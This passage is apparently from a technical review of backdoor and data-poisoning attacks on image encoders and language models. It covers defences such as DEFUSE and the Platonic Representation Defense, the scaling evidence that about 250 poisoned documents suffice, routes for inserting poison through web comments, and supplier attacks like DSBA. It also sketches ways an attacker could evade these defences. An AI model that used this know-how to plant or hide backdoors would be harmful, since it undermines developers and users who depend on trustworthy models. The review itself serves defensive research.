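With two anchors, if the teacher's list is (0.8, 0.2) and the student's is (0.5, 0.5), the loss is about 0.19. It is zero when the two lists match. The student thus learns, without labels, which images are similar.

Saha and colleagues report that distilling the poisoned encoder into a student model on a small dataset neutralised their attack. The defence assumes that this dataset is clean and that training on it won't reduce accuracy much. Distillation can't help when a trigger works without any poisoning. BLTO's trigger, for example, also worked on clean CIFAR-10 encoders, and there's no reason to expect a student trained on clean data to resist it better than they did.

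DECREE and SSL-Cleanse examine the finished encoder instead. DECREE looks for concentrated groups of embeddings. SSL-Cleanse clusters embeddings to obtain substitute labels, reconstructs a possible trigger and then tries to remove the backdoor, according to the combined accounts in *DEFUSE* and Chen and colleagues' *The Platonic Defense*. If SSL-Cleanse favours small triggers, as its supervised counterpart Neural Cleanse does, it could also have difficulty with triggers that cover the whole image.

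*DEFUSE* reports that DECREE found 76.7% of the triggered images for a backdoor on CLIP, and that 97.4% of the images it flagged had a trigger. For SSL-Backdoor, BadEncoder and DRUPE, it found only 0.1% of the triggered images. These results may understate how well DECREE works, because it was built to judge a whole encoder rather than single images. Still, an inspection method that detects one family of attacks but misses three others can't show that a downloaded encoder is safe.

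Although fine-pruning failed on contrastive encoders, Li and colleagues had more success with channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, which removes channels that react too strongly. (A channel is one of the many outputs of a network layer.) For each channel, the program calculates from the weights alone an upper limit on how much it can magnify a small change in its input. In layer k, it removes every channel whose limit exceeds

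$$\mu_k + u\,\sigma_k$$

where μₖ is the average limit in that layer, σₖ is the standard deviation and u is a number that the defender chooses. At u = 2.4, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.3% and clean accuracy was 80.4%.

The pruning worked on the contrastive model only for a narrow range of u, from 2.2 to 3.0, compared with 1.8 to 6.5 on the supervised model. Li and colleagues chose u by measuring clean accuracy at many values and looking for the point where the curve bends. The pruning needs no data, but choosing u this way requires labelled images for some downstream task.

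Pruning can also be combined with the density filter. The attack success rate was 43.8% after the stricter filter, and pruning the retrained encoder reduced it to 12.6%, with a clean accuracy of about 79.6%. So the defender doesn't need to get the filter's settings exactly right, at least against an attack that wasn't designed to survive both steps.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

DEFUSE and the Platonic Representation Defense, both from the summer of 2026, leave the encoder unchanged and check each image that a user submits. All five researchers behind the Platonic Representation Defense also worked on DEFUSE, so neither is an independent test of the other.

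*DEFUSE* rests on the idea that an embedding should describe the image it came from. The defender trains an image generator G to draw a picture from the embedding that the suspect encoder f produces. A separate trusted encoder φ then compares the drawing with the original:

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\varphi(x),\ \varphi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

Suppose a picture of a street carries a trigger for "banana". The suspect encoder gives it an embedding like that of a banana, so the generator produces an image of a banana. The trusted encoder finds little similarity between that image and the street picture, so the score is low. By default, DEFUSE flags images with a score below 0.1.

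DEFUSE compares the content of images instead of their pixels, because an embedding keeps too little detail to reproduce an image exactly. Even a good reconstruction of a dog may show it from another angle. For a backdoor on CLIP, comparing content with DINOv2 as the trusted encoder gave an AUC of 0.997, while pixel distance gave 0.735. For CTRL, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.61.

DeDe, the earlier defence by Hou and colleagues, also rebuilds images, but its decoder gets part of the original image as well as the embedding. The decoder can then rebuild most of the image without using the embedding, so DeDe can miss the trigger's effect. In a test on small traffic-sign images, shrinking the trigger to 4 pixels made the reconstructions more faithful and reduced DeDe's AUC to 82.4%, although the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

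The defender doesn't have to know the attack or the training data of the encoder being checked. They do need a pretrained generator, a clean trusted encoder, and many queries to the encoder being checked in order to train the generator. In the experiments, the generator was Stable Diffusion XL, which was adapted using the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet100. Detection changed little even when that training set contained 30,000 poisoned images, about 3% of the total.

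The table shows how DEFUSE performed on test images. The test apparently used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, and the last column is calculated on that assumption:

| Attack | Triggered images found | Flagged images with a trigger | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | 20% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | 23% |
| BLTO | 86.8% | 81.4% | 20% |
| Backdoor on CLIP | 98.0% | 92.3% | 8% |
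| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | 17% |
| DRUPE | 80.2% | 84.7% | 14% |
| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | 19% |

These results are better than those of the four other methods in the comparison. In a deployed system, however, triggered images would be rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images carried the SSL-Backdoor trigger, DEFUSE would find about 85 of them and wrongly flag about 20,000 clean images. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

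DEFUSE can also filter training data. Under the same conditions as PatchSearch, with 1% poison and at most 10% of the data removed, it gave these results:

| Attack | Poison found | Attack success rate afterwards | Poison found with the classifier | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 43.8% | 49.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| BadEncoder | 39.4% | 87.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Backdoor on CLIP | 92.6% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
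| BadCLIP | 73.4% | 73.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

One likely reason for the weak result on SSL-Backdoor is that its poisoned training images show the target class. A Rottweiler with a patch has the embedding of a Rottweiler, so the drawing matches the original. The mismatch appears only at test time, when the patch is on something else. This doesn't explain the equally weak result on BadEncoder. With the classifier and its 10,000 clean images, DEFUSE found nearly all the poison, including the image–text poison that PatchSearch had missed.

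Instead of rejecting a flagged image, DEFUSE can repair it by adding noise, regenerating the image from the noisy version and classifying the result. This reduced how often the BadCLIP attack produced the attacker's chosen answer from 88.9% to zero, but the system then classified only 28.4% of the triggered images correctly.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that adds faint noise to a triggered image to make it match its reconstruction. The AUC fell to 0.78, then rose to 0.90 when the defender added random noise too. But the attacker didn't anticipate the defender's noise, and the paper gives no attack success rate for the altered images. Some of them may have matched their reconstructions because the attacker's noise had broken the backdoor.

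### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

The Platonic Representation Defense takes its name from a hypothesis that large models, trained separately, come to represent the world in similar ways. Chen and colleagues compared eight models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, and found that they largely represented the same images as similar. Versions of the models with random weights showed almost no such overlap. If a suspect encoder represents an image as similar to different images than trusted encoders do, this may therefore be a sign of a backdoor.

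Embeddings from different encoders have different lengths and can't be compared directly. The defender trains a network that brings them into a common form, h for the suspect encoder and h₁ to h_K for the K trusted ones, called references. The energy E measures how badly they fit together:

$$-E = a\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(h, h_k) + b$$

Training sets the numbers a and b along with the rest of the network, using only clean images. All the embeddings in a matched example come from the same image, while some of those in a mismatched example come from other images. The network learns to give matched examples a low energy and mismatched ones a high energy by treating 1/(1 + exp(E)), where E is the energy, as the probability that an example is matched.

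Suppose training gives a = 10 and b = −5. If the average similarity is 0.9, the energy is −4 and the probability of a match is 98%. If the similarity is 0.2, the energy is 3 and the probability is about 5%. The defender sets an energy threshold between these two values and flags everything above it.

A second version of the network corrects embeddings. During training, it learns to use the references' embeddings of an image to remove random noise added to a clean embedding of the same image. At test time, it moves a suspicious embedding to where the references' embeddings indicate it should be.

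Chen and colleagues tested this with two references, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, an image–text model. Across seven attacks on a DINO encoder, the average attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, whereas DEFUSE's redrawing didn't restore the correct answer for most of them. The average success rate of two attacks on CLIP fell from 98.8% to zero.

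The starting value of 99% is much higher than most of these attacks reach by poisoning alone. Chen and colleagues implanted the backdoors by further training a finished encoder on poisoned images, with an extra loss term to preserve its behaviour on clean images. The results therefore apply best to encoders that an attacker has modified and uploaded. A weaker backdoor from a poisoned web scrape might change the embeddings less and be harder to detect.

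A user who has two trusted encoders and is free to choose could switch to one of them instead of correcting the suspect one, especially since the correction relies heavily on what the trusted encoders have learned. There can be good reasons to keep the suspect encoder, for example if existing software expects its embeddings.

### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove two statements about the energy. The first concerns an ideal energy, E\*, which equals −log p(S | R) apart from a term that depends only on the references. Here S is the suspect encoder's embedding and R stands for the references' embeddings. The average energies then satisfy

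$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^*] \ \ge\ I(S;R)$$

I(S; R) is the mutual information between S and R when both come from the same image. The guaranteed gap grows as I(S; R) increases. If the encoders had nothing in common, I(S; R) would be zero and the score would be useless.

A gap between averages doesn't say how often single images end up on the wrong side of the threshold. The second statement deals with this. Let γ be the gap for the trained network and κ a number that limits how widely the energies spread around their averages. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the share of errors on each side is at most

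$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

In one experiment with a backdoored CLIP encoder, γ was 3.24. The limit would be about 0.5% if κ were 0.5 and 27% if κ were 1.

Chen and colleagues note that if the energy stays within a fixed range, half the width of that range is always a suitable κ. But the gap can't be larger than the range, so with this κ, γ is at most 2κ and the error limit is at least exp(−0.5), or about 61%, which is worse than guessing. The guarantee becomes useful only if the energies cluster tightly around their averages, and someone has to measure whether they do.

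A larger problem is the proof's definition of "mismatched", which pairs the suspect encoder's embedding of one image with the references' embeddings of another image picked at random. Two random images usually have little in common, such as a banana and a street. A backdoor that makes the encoder embed images of streets like images of bananas produces the same kind of mismatch, so the proof describes it reasonably well.

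An adversary can choose a less obvious error, such as having a stop sign read as a speed limit sign, which only requires moving the embedding from one traffic sign to another. In the example with a = 10 and b = −5, the threshold halfway between the energies of −4 and 3 is −0.5. If two kinds of traffic sign have a similarity of 0.7, the energy is −2, which is below the threshold, so the image passes. This can happen however high the average over random pairs is. An attacker who controls training could also penalise the suspect encoder for high energy on triggered images, much as DRUPE trains an encoder to hide its clusters. The proof doesn't cover such an encoder either.

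Chen and colleagues' own test of a stronger attacker concerns the references. They used four of them and simulated an attacker who had compromised some:

| Compromised references | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0% |
| One, other than SigLIP2 | 59% to 60% | 0% |
| SigLIP2 only | 32.7% | 25.7% |
| Two, without SigLIP2 | 50% to 53% | 0% to 0.5% |
| Two, including SigLIP2 | 4% to 8% | 46% to 78% |
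| Three, without SigLIP2 | 34.9% | 3.9% |
| Three, including SigLIP2 | under 1% | 68% to 96% |
| All four | 0% | 100% |

The defence relied on SigLIP2 more than on its other three references. It still worked when any two of the others were compromised, but when SigLIP2 alone was compromised, a quarter of the attacks got through. Clean accuracy also dropped in this simulation, which a user would notice. A real backdoor doesn't affect clean images, so the user might get no such warning.

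Chen and colleagues treat three or four compromised references as largely outside their threat model. That is reasonable if an attacker has to break into each encoder separately, but less so if the attacker poisons web data, because encoders from different developers may have been trained on the same pages. If the same poison reached the suspect encoder and its references, they could all make the same mistake and the energy would stay low. Mutual information doesn't help, because a shared backdoor counts as agreement just as a shared ability to recognise dogs does.

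Using reference models trained in different ways offers some protection, because a false caption can affect an image–text model but not an encoder trained without captions. However, SigLIP2, the reference that matters most to this defence, is trained on captions, and experiments so far have needed the fewest poisoned examples to attack image–text models. SigLIP2 may therefore be one of the easier references to poison.

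## Does a larger or better filtered training set make poisoning harder?

A larger training set makes poisoning harder if an attack needs a fixed share of the data, but not if it needs a fixed number of examples. Both hypotheses are special cases of

$$N = N_0\left(\frac{D}{D_0}\right)^{b}$$

Here N₀ poisoned examples are enough in a training set of size D₀, and N are enough in one of size D. A fixed share corresponds to b = 1 and a fixed number to b = 0. With a value in between, growth gives the developer some protection. The table starts from 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million, the amount that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor on CLIP:

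| Training pairs | Fixed share (b = 1) | In between (b = 0.5) | Fixed number (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 30 million | 3,000 | about 950 | 300 |
| 300 million | 30,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the two hypotheses' predictions differ by a factor of 100. If 300 pairs are still enough, the required poisoning rate falls from 0.01% to 0.0001%.

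For image–text models, an attack probably needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs, regardless of the size of the training set. Carlini and Terzis's backdoor tests suggested this, although their targeted attacks on datasets of 3 million and 15 million pairs were inconclusive. Bansal and colleagues kept 1,500 poisoned pairs and increased the clean data from 500,000 pairs to 1.5 million and 3 million. The attack succeeded about 99% of the time at all three sizes.

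That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test would have come out the same under either hypothesis. Bansal and colleagues' attack also worked with only 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, so 1,500 was far more than it needed at any of these sizes. The test did show that dataset size affects repair. After CleanCLIP, the attack still succeeded about 25% of the time on the model trained on 500,000 pairs, and less often on the models trained on more.

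*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which attacks CLIP through its text, reports a more informative test, in which the poisoning rate stayed constant while the dataset grew, so the number of poisoned examples grew too. On both Conceptual Captions and YFCC, the success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples and then levelled off. It should have stayed the same if only the poisoning rate mattered. Larger datasets may also have meant more weight updates, which could explain part of the rise.

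### Language models and 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of the two hypotheses. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing power. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on twice as many tokens as in the main runs.

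The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and repeated each setting with three random seeds. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options.

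Souly and colleagues counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, they saw no successful attack.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack had needed the same share of the data for both models, poisoning the largest would have taken about 5,400 documents.

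The experiment can't show that the number is exactly constant. Since 100 documents failed and 250 worked, the minimum for each model lies between the two, and it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment detecting it. Over a 22-fold increase in data, that would correspond to b ≈ 0.3. A hundredfold larger dataset would then need about four times as much poison, far less than the hundredfold increase that a fixed share would require. The training runs suggest a smaller effect, because the backdoors appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents in models of different sizes, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

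Another difficulty is that the larger datasets were used to train larger models. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which might hide some of the dilution of the poison by clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes.

Souly and colleagues therefore ran further tests on models of a fixed size. In one, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of how much clean data lay between them. But even the lowest of these rates is hundreds of times higher than the 0.00016% in the largest pretraining run, so the test provides little evidence about extreme dilution.

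Fine-tuning allowed a wider comparison. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 34 when n is 100,000. Other formulas could fit equally well, according to the paper. The formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German gives 32 to 37 examples over the same range, while the experiments needed 50 to 90. The formulas are rough, but the measurements also show little dependence on the amount of clean data.

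### What the number depends on

The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate (how much each update changes the weights) for GPT-3.5 Turbo by a factor of 16, the number of examples needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90. Each poisoned example also had less effect when the poison was concentrated in a few batches than when it was spread over many. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

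The experiments tested only a narrow set of behaviours. More complex ones, such as an AI agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances, might take more poisoned data to implant. It is also unknown whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic safety training. Dolma, an open collection of training text, was published with three trillion tokens, more than eleven times as many as the largest dataset tested.

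Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They then measured how often the model preferred the favoured company on new questions. They set the poison as a share of the tokens and didn't design the experiment to compare the two hypotheses, but their settings allow a comparison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which gives these approximate numbers:

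| Model size | Share of tokens poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In the first two rows, and again in the last two, the poisoned share differs by a factor of ten, but the number of poisoned tokens and the effect are similar. At a constant share of 0.001%, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. These results are more consistent with poisoning requiring a fixed number of tokens than a fixed share of the training set. However, model size also varied, and each result averages only three pairs of companies with 20 test questions each.

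### General damage depends on the share

A backdoor adds one narrow behaviour. An adversary who wants to make the whole model worse has to compete with all the clean data, so the poisoning rate should matter more. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's quality on ordinary text declines as this rate, ε, increases. They measured the relative increase in perplexity and found that it roughly followed a power law:

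$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, although a simple argument predicts a = 2. If a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the loss, the loss rises with the square of that movement. Halder and colleagues prove that this kind of smooth model can't generally produce non-integer exponents.

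In their explanation, a few rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data. A learner can weaken the poison by limiting the influence of any single example, but a stricter limit also discards more useful information. The best limit depends on ε, which produces the fractional exponent.

They worked this out exactly for a form of linear regression in which every example carries information about one of P coefficients. D is the number of examples, and q describes how rare extreme examples are, with a larger q making them rarer. The theory has two regimes:

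| Regime | What poison does | Exponent a | For q = 2 | For q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P/D stays fixed as ε shrinks | One poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones for its coefficient | q/(q + 2) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Clean data becomes ample first | Many clean examples dilute the poison for every coefficient | 2 − 2/q | 1 | 1.5 |

At q = 2, reducing the poisoning rate a hundredfold cuts the damage to 1/10 in the first regime and 1/100 in the second. At q = 4, the same reduction cuts it to about 1/22 and 1/1,000, respectively. Simulations of the regression model matched both exponents for values of q from 1.5 to 4.

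The language models in the study had 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters and trained on 8.7 billion to 39.9 billion tokens of web text. The poison was either gibberish or text that switched to French. The exponent a and the constant C drifted during training and varied with model size. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that extending the analysis from regression to language models requires assumptions that nobody has established yet.

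Halder and colleagues did not measure whether a backdoor worked, so their results neither support nor contradict the figure of 250 documents. Taken together, the two studies suggest that a backdoor could work just as well in a larger dataset while standard tests became less likely to show developers that anything was wrong. If the same 250 documents are enough in a dataset a hundred times larger, the poisoned fraction ε is a hundred times smaller, and the damage to ordinary quality should shrink with it. This is an extrapolation, because Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than backdoor studies do and caution that the same law may not hold at very low ones.

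### Image encoders without captions

No comparable test has turned up for contrastive image encoders. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) introduces the attack of that name and reports that it works about equally well on pretraining sets of different sizes. This would support the view that an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned images if that number stayed the same across the sets, or a fixed share of the training set if the poisoning rate stayed the same.

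Liu and colleagues also tried PoisonedEncoder on the full ImageNet dataset, where it succeeded in 70% of runs on the face-mask task, compared with 90% to 100% on the smaller datasets. At their usual poisoning rate of 1%, the ImageNet attack would have used about 12,800 poisoned images, while the attacks on the smaller datasets used 500 or 1,000. The attack did not improve with many more poisoned images. The difference in success rates could be chance, since there were only ten runs per setting, and the datasets also differ in other ways.

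The result from language models may not carry over to contrastive methods such as SimCLR, because these compare each image with others in its batch. If 1% of the images are poisoned and a batch holds 512, a poisoned image shares its batch with about five other poisoned images on average. The loss pushes their embeddings apart, but the adversary wants all images with the trigger to have similar embeddings. If 0.01% are poisoned, the average falls to 0.05. Adding clean data might therefore help the attack in this respect, even if it weakens the attack in others. An experiment to test this would have to add clean images while keeping the number of poisoned images constant and the number of updates comparable.

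### From a web page to the training set

A larger scrape also gives outsiders more places to contribute. In 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that an adversary could realistically tamper with well-known data sources. Some datasets consist of links, and the content at a link can change after the dataset is published. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an adversary could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. According to Souly and colleagues, this would be about 0.27% of Dolma, well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest run.

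Graf and colleagues point out that such estimates don't follow the altered text through the developer's own processing, which discards most of what a crawler collects. Wikipedia is also a small source, with only 0.067% of the documents in the more recent Dolma 3. So they developed HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how likely it is that text from outsiders ends up in a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

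$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts outside text}) \times P(\text{text captured}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

They applied it to public comment sections. To avoid affecting real websites, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They then ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3:

| Stage | Share that remains |
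|---|---|
| Page has a comment section (181,857 pages checked) | 3.4% |
| Comment is still there after text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the filter for English text | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The result is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but it measures only exposure. An adversary would have to reach every page with comments to affect 0.13% of the documents. Graf and colleagues estimate that an adversary would have to try between 100,000 and one million pages to get 250 documents into the final dataset.

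The real risk could be lower. Many sites may block spam in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, and AI companies may crawl and filter differently from the single pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested. The comparison with 250 documents is also doubtful, because the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments averaged fewer than 40 words and appeared on pages about something else. Nobody knows how many such comments would create a backdoor.

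### What filtering removes

The three filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with inserted comments and 92.8% of the pages that kept their ordinary comments, so the poison made little difference to whether a page was rejected.

How much filtering helps depends on whether an attack needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of pages. Suppose a crawl contains 100 million pages with comments, of which 10,000 (0.01%) are poisoned, and filtering leaves 7.2 million pages, of which about 550 (0.0076%) are poisoned. The number of poisoned pages has fallen by a factor of 18, but their share has fallen by only about a quarter. Filtering therefore does little against an attack that depends on the share. It helps more against one that depends on the number, but mainly because it shrinks the dataset, and a developer who crawls more pages to replace the rejected ones will also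 bring in new poisoned pages.

Some processing steps did remove poison. Online adverts were not a workable way to insert it, because the extraction tools leave their content out of the plain text. Extraction also lost 28% of the comments. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues tested this on several kinds of poison. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims. A rewriting model is supposed to keep a text's meaning, so claims that read like ordinary opinion can survive.

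Graf and colleagues propose further safeguards that they have not tested. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post, and moderate repetitive comments.

### Curation by another model

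Builders of large image datasets often use a pretrained model to decide which images to keep. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, describe three such systems and warn that all of them draw on large amounts of unchecked data. LAION, a public collection of 5.85 billion image–text pairs, includes only pairs whose image and caption scored above a similarity threshold under an existing CLIP model. A standard baseline in DataComp, a benchmark for data selection methods, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. DINOv2's developers started from trusted collections such as ImageNet and searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, ending up with 142 million.

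Like SafeCLIP, a similarity filter can catch false captions, but it would probably keep a picture of real bananas with a small patch, because the caption is true. If the CLIP model used for filtering has the same backdoor, it could also score a false caption as a good match.

DINOv2's method has a similar weakness. A Rottweiler photo with a small patch added still looks like the Rottweiler photos in ImageNet, so DINOv2's search for similar images would probably select it. The final dataset is about 12% as large as the pool of web images. In the worst case, the search would keep every poisoned image, and filtering would raise the poisoning rate more than eightfold.

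Gupta and Passerone propose a defence that checks the selected images for poisoning before training. ImageBind, a public pretrained model, turns each image into an embedding, and a simple classifier then labels the image clean or poisoned. They tested 20 versions of the detector on 176,200 images from three datasets, using three kinds of attack, and a support vector machine worked best as the classifier. The classifier learns from examples of known attacks, so it may miss an attack that nobody has included, although developers can add a detector for each new one. The method also depends on ImageBind giving poisoned images recognisably different embeddings from clean ones.

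### Why removing duplicates is not a security measure

LAION, DataComp and DINOv2 remove duplicates, as do most developers of language models, to make the data more varied and to avoid training on the same thing repeatedly. When Graf and colleagues added duplicate removal to HALFLIFE, this did not change how many poisoned pages survived.

Programs that remove duplicates compare whole documents or images, while the poisoned examples in a backdoor attack may have only the trigger in common. Carlini and Terzis, for example, put a small patch on many different pictures. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, both the opening text and the gibberish that followed varied between documents. Two web pages with the same comment also count as different documents if the rest of the text differs.

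*CorruptEncoder* reports that PatchSearch, a program built to find repeated patches, detected only 37.1% of the attack's poisoned images, and only 17 of 650 for a more advanced version of the attack. The paper attributes the low detection rate to the varied backgrounds around the trigger.

Removing duplicates can stop attacks that rely on crude repetition. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack pairs one photograph with several captions, so a developer who keeps only one caption per photograph would remove most of the poison. If the poisoned examples differ from one another, however, deduplication can slightly raise the poisoning rate. Gupta and Passerone report that deduplication shrank DINOv2's pool of web images by 10% to 20%. If it removed 20% of a dataset but none of the poison, a poisoning rate of 0.01% would become 0.0125%.

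## Does the damage survive fine-tuning and reuse in other systems?

One encoder can end up in many products. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives the examples of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about images and use the public encoders CLIP and EVA. Their developers kept these encoders fixed while training the rest of the system. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy add image retrieval and safety-critical applications, where the people who run the system often can't see the encoder's weights.

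### What carries a backdoor into a new task

If a user keeps the encoder f fixed, the classifier g that they train on top receives only embeddings. Suppose f gives an image with the trigger, x\*, exactly the same embedding as an ordinary picture r of the target class. Then, for every possible g,

$$f(x_*) = f(r)\ \Rightarrow\ g(f(x_*)) = g(f(r))$$

Clean labelled data can't help here, because g can't distinguish the two images. In practice the embeddings are similar rather than identical, so a classifier may still separate them by luck.

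Retraining the encoder changes f itself, which could break the link between x\* and r. But clean data don't contain the trigger, so the loss never directly pushes x\* away from r, and the backdoor weakens only as a side effect. This may be why training CLIP further on clean pairs with its usual loss hardly weakened a patch backdoor, while adding a self-supervised loss did weaken it.

The classes in the new task matter too, although the CTRL experiments showed that a trigger can cause errors even when the new task lacks its target class. In 2023, Li and colleagues tested four training methods, with transfer in both directions between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The triggered accuracies below follow from the losses they report:

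| Pretraining and downstream data | Training method | Clean images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 46.7% | 14.3% |
| | SimCLR | 53.3% | 18.1% |
| | BYOL | 60.7% | 16.4% |
| | MoCo | 55.7% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 15.1% | 7.2% |
| | SimCLR | 30.1% | 3.9% |
| | BYOL | 32.1% | 8.7% |
| | MoCo | 28.3% | 4.7% |

Most of the triggered images went to a single wrong class. If all of them had done so on CIFAR-10, accuracy would have been 10%, not far below the 14% to 18% in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that the triggered images form a tight group near whichever new class most resembles the original target.

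The damage also occurs in supervised learning. On CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder's accuracy fell by 32.4 percentage points, almost as much as SimCLR's 35.2. Its accuracy fell much less in the other direction, but it was only 15.1% on clean images there, so it could not have fallen far.

Li and colleagues describe the test as fine-tuning, but they trained only a classifier and left the poisoned encoder unchanged. The results therefore show that a backdoor can survive a change of task, but not whether it can survive retraining of the encoder. The comparison also lacks an encoder trained on clean data, which would show how much the trigger lowers accuracy just by altering the image.

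### Suppliers who control the training

BadEncoder was the first well-known attack by a malicious supplier, who can change the encoder's weights directly. *DSBA*, from March 2026, takes over its two aims and combines them in one loss. In simplified notation, the supplier starts from a clean encoder f and trains a copy f′ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{mean}\,\cos\big(f'(x_*),\,z\big)\;-\;\lambda\,\text{mean}\,\cos\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)$$

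The first term pulls the embedding of every image with the trigger towards z, which combines the embeddings of several reference images from the target class. The second keeps the embeddings of clean images where the original encoder put them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. As with BadEncoder, the success rates can't be compared with those for poisoned web scrapes.

DSBA adds a second network that generates a different faint trigger for each image. Training alternates between this network and the encoder. Additional loss terms make triggered images look normal and spread their embeddings like those of clean images. The attack took about ten hours on one GPU. Across nine combinations of pretraining and downstream data, its success rate ranged from 93% to 99.7%, and accuracy on clean images stayed within three percentage points of a clean encoder's.

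Some of these combinations have no classes in common. Encoders pretrained on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10 carried a backdoor into tasks with traffic signs (93% success) and house numbers (95%). This is possible because the supplier can choose reference images from the intended task. *DSBA* assumes an attacker with no knowledge of downstream tasks, but its supplement describes choosing reference images for each pair of target task and target class. If the supplier guessed the wrong task, the trigger would cause errors but not necessarily the intended one, as in the tests by Li and colleagues.

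The paper reports an average success rate of 96% for DSBA and 54% for CTRL, the frequency pattern described earlier. That gap is weak evidence of which trigger is better, because CTRL was designed for an attacker who can't control the training process. *DSBA* also acknowledges that its attack matters only to customers who get their encoder from an untrusted source.

### A face encoder with a hidden trigger

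*FIDA*, from August 2026, applies the same approach to faces. Its triggers are thicker eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard, which are added digitally but could pass for a person's ordinary appearance. The supplier retrains a clean SimCLR encoder on about 25,000 face photographs, using ten reference images of the target class. The victim then freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on clean labelled data.

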